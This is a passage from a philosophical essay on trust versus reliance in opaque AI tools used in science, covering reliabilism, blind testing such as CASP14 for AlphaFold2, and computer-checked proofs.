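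Nickel's discussion of justification nevertheless supports Koskinen. He recommends that people who cannot assess a technology themselves look for evidence that its designers will suffer an effective penalty if it fails, and that independent parties who share the users' values have staked their reputations on it. Both kinds of evidence are about people, even though Nickel thinks we can trust the machine itself. He does not, however, demand as much understanding of the machine from these people as Koskinen does.

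Such evidence can help trust last, even when the tool would work without it. Nickel compares this with a puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about why justification matters if a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there without it. Plato answers that beliefs without good reasons are easily lost. Nickel imagines someone who trusts a social network only because her friends have had no trouble with it. If one friend blames the site for a leak that was the friend's own fault, her trust may vanish. If she knew that an independent body had checked the site, she might hesitate to give up that trust.

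In practice, the feeling of trust and its justification also affect each other. People who have stopped questioning a tool tend to stop checking it, as Rosalind Coleman stopped reviewing her postdoctoral fellow's data. A laboratory that had good reasons to trust a classifier may therefore fail to notice when those reasons no longer hold.

The old rope raises a different difficulty for Koskinen, because the climber can judge it by its history without asking its maker. But the climber knows how ropes wear out, so she can tell whether the falls it has survived are a good guide to how it will handle the next one, while the river team has no such knowledge of its classifier.

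### Foundation models as tools or partners

In *Foundation models for research*, Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025) apply the distinction between trust and reliance to foundation models, which developers train on large bodies of data and scientists can use for many tasks. They cite Ryan but not Koskinen, and like Ryan, they conclude that scientists should rely on the models and reserve trust for people and organisations.

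They first consider the model as a research tool and compare it with a database of proteins. A scientist who queries the database can trace each answer to particular records and then to the original experiments. Answers from a model trained on the same data usually can't be traced this way. The model also answers many kinds of question, and reliable answers to one kind do not guarantee reliable answers to another.

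Scientists must therefore also consider the organisation behind the model. Bruynseels and colleagues find a double lack of transparency, because the model is opaque and the company may not disclose how it was built. For example, when Google DeepMind released AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins, it withheld the code for six months. An organisation can make and keep commitments even though it cannot feel goodwill, just as a pilot commits to flying safely whatever she feels about her passengers. Bruynseels and colleagues think this is enough for a modest form of trust.

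AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task on their own, look more like research partners. Bruynseels and colleagues deny that scientists can trust these agents, and propose a "thick" form of reliance instead, since the agents have no goodwill and any commitments belong to their designers. A driver may rely on her car to warn her about pedestrians as well as to brake, because its designers built in a concern for safety. Similarly, scientists could expect an AI agent to follow their field's accepted procedures and embody its values.

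Thick reliance describes well what scientists want from an AI agent, but they still need grounds for it. The developers of the liver classifier, for example, cannot tell the team which values guided its grades for borderline samples. Bruynseels and colleagues recommend openness, which would overcome company secrecy and let other laboratories test a model, but would not by itself explain why the model gave a particular answer.

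Their more promising suggestion is that an AI agent that writes out its reasoning could count as having good reasons if its steps are clear and follow accepted procedures, and if others can check the facts it uses. The written reasoning would amount to what Koskinen calls a public justification, so it need not match what happened inside the model. If an agent calculated the link between concentration and liver damage from the team's own measurements, the statistician could check the calculation line by line, which she cannot do with the image classifier's grades.

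## Whether tests can vouch for an opaque tool without trust in people

The river team cannot check how its classifier arrives at a grade, but it can check how often the grades are right. Many scientists would say this check is enough, and process reliabilism, a well-known theory of knowledge, supports them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed the theory in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. A poor machine may make one good cup by luck, but a good cup from a reliable machine raises the chance that the next one will be good too.

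The theory in its usual form does not require people to know that the process is reliable. Someone who looks up a result in an algebra textbook can be justified in believing it because algebra is in fact reliable, even if he could not defend algebra to a sceptic. This makes the theory attractive to anyone who has to use a tool that nobody fully understands.

### Computational reliabilism and its four sources

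Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply Goldman's theory to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing a claim about a simulation's results if her belief comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. She does not have to follow every step of the calculation, which she could not do if the simulation were essentially epistemically opaque.

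Durán and Formanek also add a requirement that Goldman's theory lacks: the researcher must give reasons for thinking that her testing methods are reliable, although she need not justify each step inside the simulation. They add it because scientists work hard to show that their simulations are reliable, and the usual form of reliabilism cannot explain why. Suppose she simulates how neighbourhoods become segregated, starting from a random arrangement of households. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, she cannot rely on the results, however good the rest of the simulation is. The tests depend on further methods that must also be reliable, and Durán and Formanek call this a "retrospective reliability chain". They admit in a footnote that they cannot say where the chain ends.

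They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The strongest is verification and validation. Verification establishes that the program correctly solves the intended equations, and validation establishes that those equations describe the world well enough for the purpose at hand, usually by comparing the results with measurements. Verification is harder to apply to an image classifier, because nobody wrote down equations for liver damage for it to solve. Scientists therefore have to rely mostly on validation.

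Robustness analysis tests whether several models with different structures give the same result. If they do, the result is probably not a quirk of one model. Durán and Formanek cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy that started from the same conditions. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other modelled travel between areas. The river team could likewise train several networks and compare their grades, but if all of them were trained on the same pathologists' labels, they might agree because they share the same mistakes.

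A history of successes and failures also counts as evidence, since programmers tend to keep methods that work and abandon those that don't. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) gives the example of Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses. Its operators had not learned to interpret its cryptic error messages. The remaining source of evidence is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak by itself because one expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

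### Koskinen's objection

Koskinen agrees that this account describes well how scientists use opaque AI and how many of them reason about it. She objects that Durán and Formanek do not distinguish trust from reliance and do not discuss agency or responsibility. No matter how many tests a program passes, scientists still depend on an opaque tool that cannot be held responsible.

Koskinen is right about the 2018 paper. Its title refers to grounds for trust, but its argument gives grounds for reliance. A reliabilist could accept this and reply that if tests can show that a tool is reliable, perhaps scientists do not need anyone to be responsible for it. Whether they do depends on what a test involves.

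### A constructed example: the 95 per cent classifier

Suppose, in a constructed example, that the developers of the liver classifier test it on 1,000 images that pathologists have already graded. It agrees with the pathologists on 950 of them, so the developers report an accuracy of 95 per cent. Someone later compares the image files and finds that 400 of them were also in the training data. Unsurprisingly, the classifier got all 400 right, because training had already adjusted it to fit them. All 50 mistakes were therefore among the 600 new images, so its accuracy on new images is 550 out of 600, or about 92 per cent.

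The drop of three percentage points in accuracy means that the error rate has risen from 5 per cent to more than 8 per cent. If the team's 50,000 images resemble the 600 new ones, the team should expect about 4,200 wrong grades instead of 2,500.

The figure of 95 per cent looked like a fact about a program, but it also depended on the care and honesty of several people:

- The person who divided the images had to keep the test images out of the training data.
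- The pathologists had to grade the test images carefully, because a "right" answer is simply one that agrees with theirs.
- The people who collected the fish had to choose species and sites like those the team would study.
- The developers had to report this test even if it was not the most flattering of several.
- The reviewers had to ask whether the two sets of images overlapped.

The developers were careless if the overlap was an accident, and they deceived the team if they arranged it to improve their score. The figure is equally wrong in both cases, and the error comes from carelessness or dishonesty, which only people are capable of. Reliabilism has not removed the need for trust here, because the team needs grounds for believing that the testers did their work properly.

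The example also counts against Koskinen. Nobody had to understand the network to discover the overlap, since comparing the files was enough, and a fresh set of images would give a better figure. The people who answer for the test have to know about the samples, the labels and the data, but not how the network tells a healthy liver from a damaged one.

### Durán's 2025 restatement

Durán has since extended computational reliabilism from simulations to other algorithms, including machine learning. He replaces the four sources with three types of reliability indicator. The first is technical performance, such as accuracy and resistance to errors. The second is scientific practice, which includes expert knowledge and the use of established theories. The third is the social construction of reliability, meaning the debates, repeated experiments and other exchanges through which a community accepts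 or rejects an algorithm and its results.

To show why technical performance is not enough, Durán uses the example of a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. Wu and Zhang used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions. Durán reports that the program classified about 95 per cent of faces correctly, but his figure, 0.954, is the chance that it would score a random photograph from the criminal group above a random one from the other group. The result was not simply overfitting, in which a program memorises its training examples. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the program, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

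Durán nevertheless denies that the program's output justifies believing that a person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the program had no connection to what researchers know about either. He also warns that developers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings, unless something such as "professional integrity" prevents it. This warning supports Koskinen because integrity is a quality of people.

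Durán's main example of the social construction of reliability concerns BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for possible treatments. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a team led by Peter Richardson used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Other researchers, led by Ennio Favalli, warned that the drug might weaken patients' defences against other viruses, such as herpes. Richardson's team accepted that some patients should avoid it, and further laboratory tests supported the original proposal. Durán considers such a debate part of what makes an algorithm reliable, because scientists use it to settle how much evidence they require and which errors they will tolerate.

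These are largely the value judgements that Wilholt said scientists must trust one another to make. Durán's restatement therefore answers part of Koskinen's objection by bringing in the people she found missing. But he treats their debates as indicators of reliability without explaining what makes a debate a good indicator. If Favalli's group had kept quiet because the company was paying them, the scientific community might have accepted the drug just as readily, but its acceptance would have been much weaker evidence. Debate is good evidence only when the participants are reasonably honest and competent, which is what the necessary trust view says about colleagues.

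He also describes a case in which accurate predictions could have misled doctors. A system that predicted the risk from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically correct because hospitals had treated those patients more intensively. A doctor who assumed that everyone had received the same care might have sent them home. No accuracy score would have revealed the problem, because the predictions matched the records.

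### Reliance and the extra factor

In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) adopt the distinction between trust and reliance that Koskinen found missing. In their survey of the field, trust is reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. They put computational reliabilism under reliance and discuss separately whether AI could ever have the extra factor.

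This division is clearer than the 2018 account, but it suggests that scientists can establish reliability first and consider moral questions later. The constructed example shows why they often cannot. The developers' honesty is one reason to believe the accuracy figure, so the extra factor already matters in the people who do the testing, even if the classifier itself lacks it.

The two 2025 publications also disagree about the face classifier. Durán and Pozzi say that people can consider it reliable because of its accuracy but cannot trust it. In his own chapter, Durán calls it unreliable, which is the better verdict because a program that is accurate only on a particular collection of photographs has not been shown to detect criminality.

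Durán and Pozzi themselves raise two problems for computational reliabilism. A medical program that usually diagnoses cancer correctly still counts as reliable after it misclassifies a patient with cancer as healthy, and it is unclear whether doctors should keep relying on it. Scientists also rarely have every relevant indicator, so they may give too much weight to the few they have. Durán and Pozzi call this second problem "the tyranny of the few", and it applies to a team that knows only the figure of 95 per cent.

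They do, however, suggest a good response to the problem of where the chain of tests ends. The indicators come from independent sources, so a fault in one need not affect the others. Like peer review and repeated experiments, this makes the chain less dependent on any one person, though it does not end the chain.

### AlphaFold2 and the blind test

A well-designed test can prevent the kind of overlap that spoiled the classifier's score. The philosopher Jakob Ortmann bases his reply to Koskinen on such a case, AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In *Of Opaque Oracles* (2025), he argues that scientists can depend on AlphaFold2 without trusting anyone to understand everything it learned in training.

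Researchers tested AlphaFold2 in 2020 in CASP14, the fourteenth round of the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction competition. The organisers collected proteins whose shapes experimenters had recently worked out, or were about to, but had not yet published, so no team could have trained its program on the answers. They gave the teams only the proteins' sequences. The teams submitted predicted shapes, and independent assessors compared these with the experimental results.

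AlphaFold2 won by a wide margin. John Jumper and colleagues, who built it, reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Both figures leave out the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each protein.

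Ortmann concludes from this case that scientists who depend on an opaque system need evidence of its reliability, not trust. But he adds that "trustable researchers" must have carried out the evaluation adequately. His account therefore still requires trust in the people who tested the network, though not in anyone who understands it. At CASP14, the testers included the experimenters who kept their results secret, the organisers who chose the proteins and the assessors who scored the predictions.

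This is a strong reply to Koskinen's demand that someone understand how the tool works, but a weaker one to the necessary trust view, which Ortmann's condition partly restores. Like Peters, Ortmann thinks people can answer for a tool by controlling and testing it, though he emphasizes the tests more.

AlphaFold2 is also unusually well suited to testing. Experimenters can measure a protein's shape without using the network, and they have little need to weigh social harms when they compare a prediction with their measurement. The liver classifier has no such independent standard for borderline samples. A blind test could show that the classifier agrees with the pathologists, but not that the pathologists drew the line between classes in an acceptable place.

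Scientists also use AlphaFold's predictions for proteins whose shapes nobody has measured. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that these untested predictions count as scientific knowledge, and also that predictions normally need support from established scientific principles. It reconciles the two claims by rejecting the assumption that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, and by treating such knowledge as something a scientific community can have even if no individual does. That would answer the question Hardwig left open about groups, but the community would still need reasons to think that the test proteins were a fair guide to the unmeasured ones.

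### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Eamon Duede, whose view of AI as a source of hypotheses Koskinen accepts, doubts that test scores alone can supply those reasons. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede 2022), he explains that developers usually take their training and test images from the same source and assume that later images will be similar. Several networks can do equally well on the test and still behave very differently in use. Rare cases can also be common when taken together, so even if each kind of unusual liver is unlikely to turn up, 50,000 images may contain many unusual livers of kinds that were missing from the test.

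Scientists have better reasons than past success to rely on a Geiger counter. Radiation passing through its gas sets off an electrical charge by a physical process, so the counter will keep working under the right conditions, whether or not its users understand that process. Galileo improved his telescopes even though the optics of his time could not properly explain how their lenses worked. This is a problem for Koskinen, who says that until recently someone understood every instrument, or at least everyone assumed so. No one in Galileo's day could have given the explanation she requires, although his telescopes were not essentially opaque, since later scientists learned the optics.

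Simulations are reliable for a different reason. Scientists know which mathematical principles the program follows and when those principles apply, even if they cannot repeat all the calculations by hand. Duede thinks this makes a simulation less opaque than it may seem. The developers of the liver classifier do not know what general rules about livers the classifier follows, if any, so they cannot use such rules to predict where it will fail.

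Scientists also cannot treat the network as an expert. An expert gives evidence and reasoning that other experts can assess. Duede argues that people cannot inspect a network's reasons for its answers in this way, even if it has them.

Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but on new grounds that philosophers have yet to work out. Those grounds might come from experimenting on networks as scientists experiment on nature. This makes him more optimistic than Koskinen, although he leaves the most important part of his account unfinished. Durán could reply that no single indicator has to be sufficient on its own, and that background knowledge can help scientists choose which unusual cases to test.

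### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics is the hardest case for Koskinen because a computer can check the justification itself. If an opaque AI system finds a long proof of an important theorem and a computer checks it, mathematicians can accept the theorem without asking how often the system has been right before.

The definitions, the theorem and every step of such a proof are written in a formal language so that a program called a proof checker can test each step against fixed logical rules. The program rejects the proof if any step fails, and it applies the same rules whether the steps came from a mathematician or an opaque network.

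This meets Koskinen's demand for a public justification that does not depend on how anyone thought of it. But it challenges the idea that a person must ultimately have checked the evidence. Duede gives the example of a physicist who accepts a theorem because a respected mathematician has proved it and reviewers have approved the proof. He quotes Hardwig's remark that "[t]he chain of appeals to authority must end somewhere", and Hardwig holds that it must end with a person who has the evidence. If a formal proof is too long for anyone to read, the chain seems to end with a program.

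Koskinen has a good answer, because the proof checker is a familiar kind of instrument. People wrote its rules, understand them and can answer for them. In Duede's terms, it resembles a simulation that follows known principles, even when nobody could repeat the whole run. Scientists who accept the proof therefore still depend on the people who built the checker, but they don't need anyone to answer for the AI. For the logical steps, they also need very little trust in the company that built the AI, since a rival can run the proof through the checker again.

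Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), a blog post prompted by an interview with the mathematician Terence Tao, argues that justification has a social side even in mathematics. At the frontier of research, it says, "somebody very skilled needs to check the 'answer.'" A proof checker can take over checking the steps, but it cannot determine whether the formal theorem states what mathematicians wanted to know. If a key term is defined wrongly, the checker may accept a correct proof about the wrong object.

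People who know the field have to make that judgement. They may also find faults that no proof checker can detect, such as a failure to credit earlier human work that the proof relies on. Koskinen warned in 2023 that language models might soon raise questions of plagiarism. Missing credit is not always plagiarism and does not make the proof invalid, but researchers can hold one another responsible for it.
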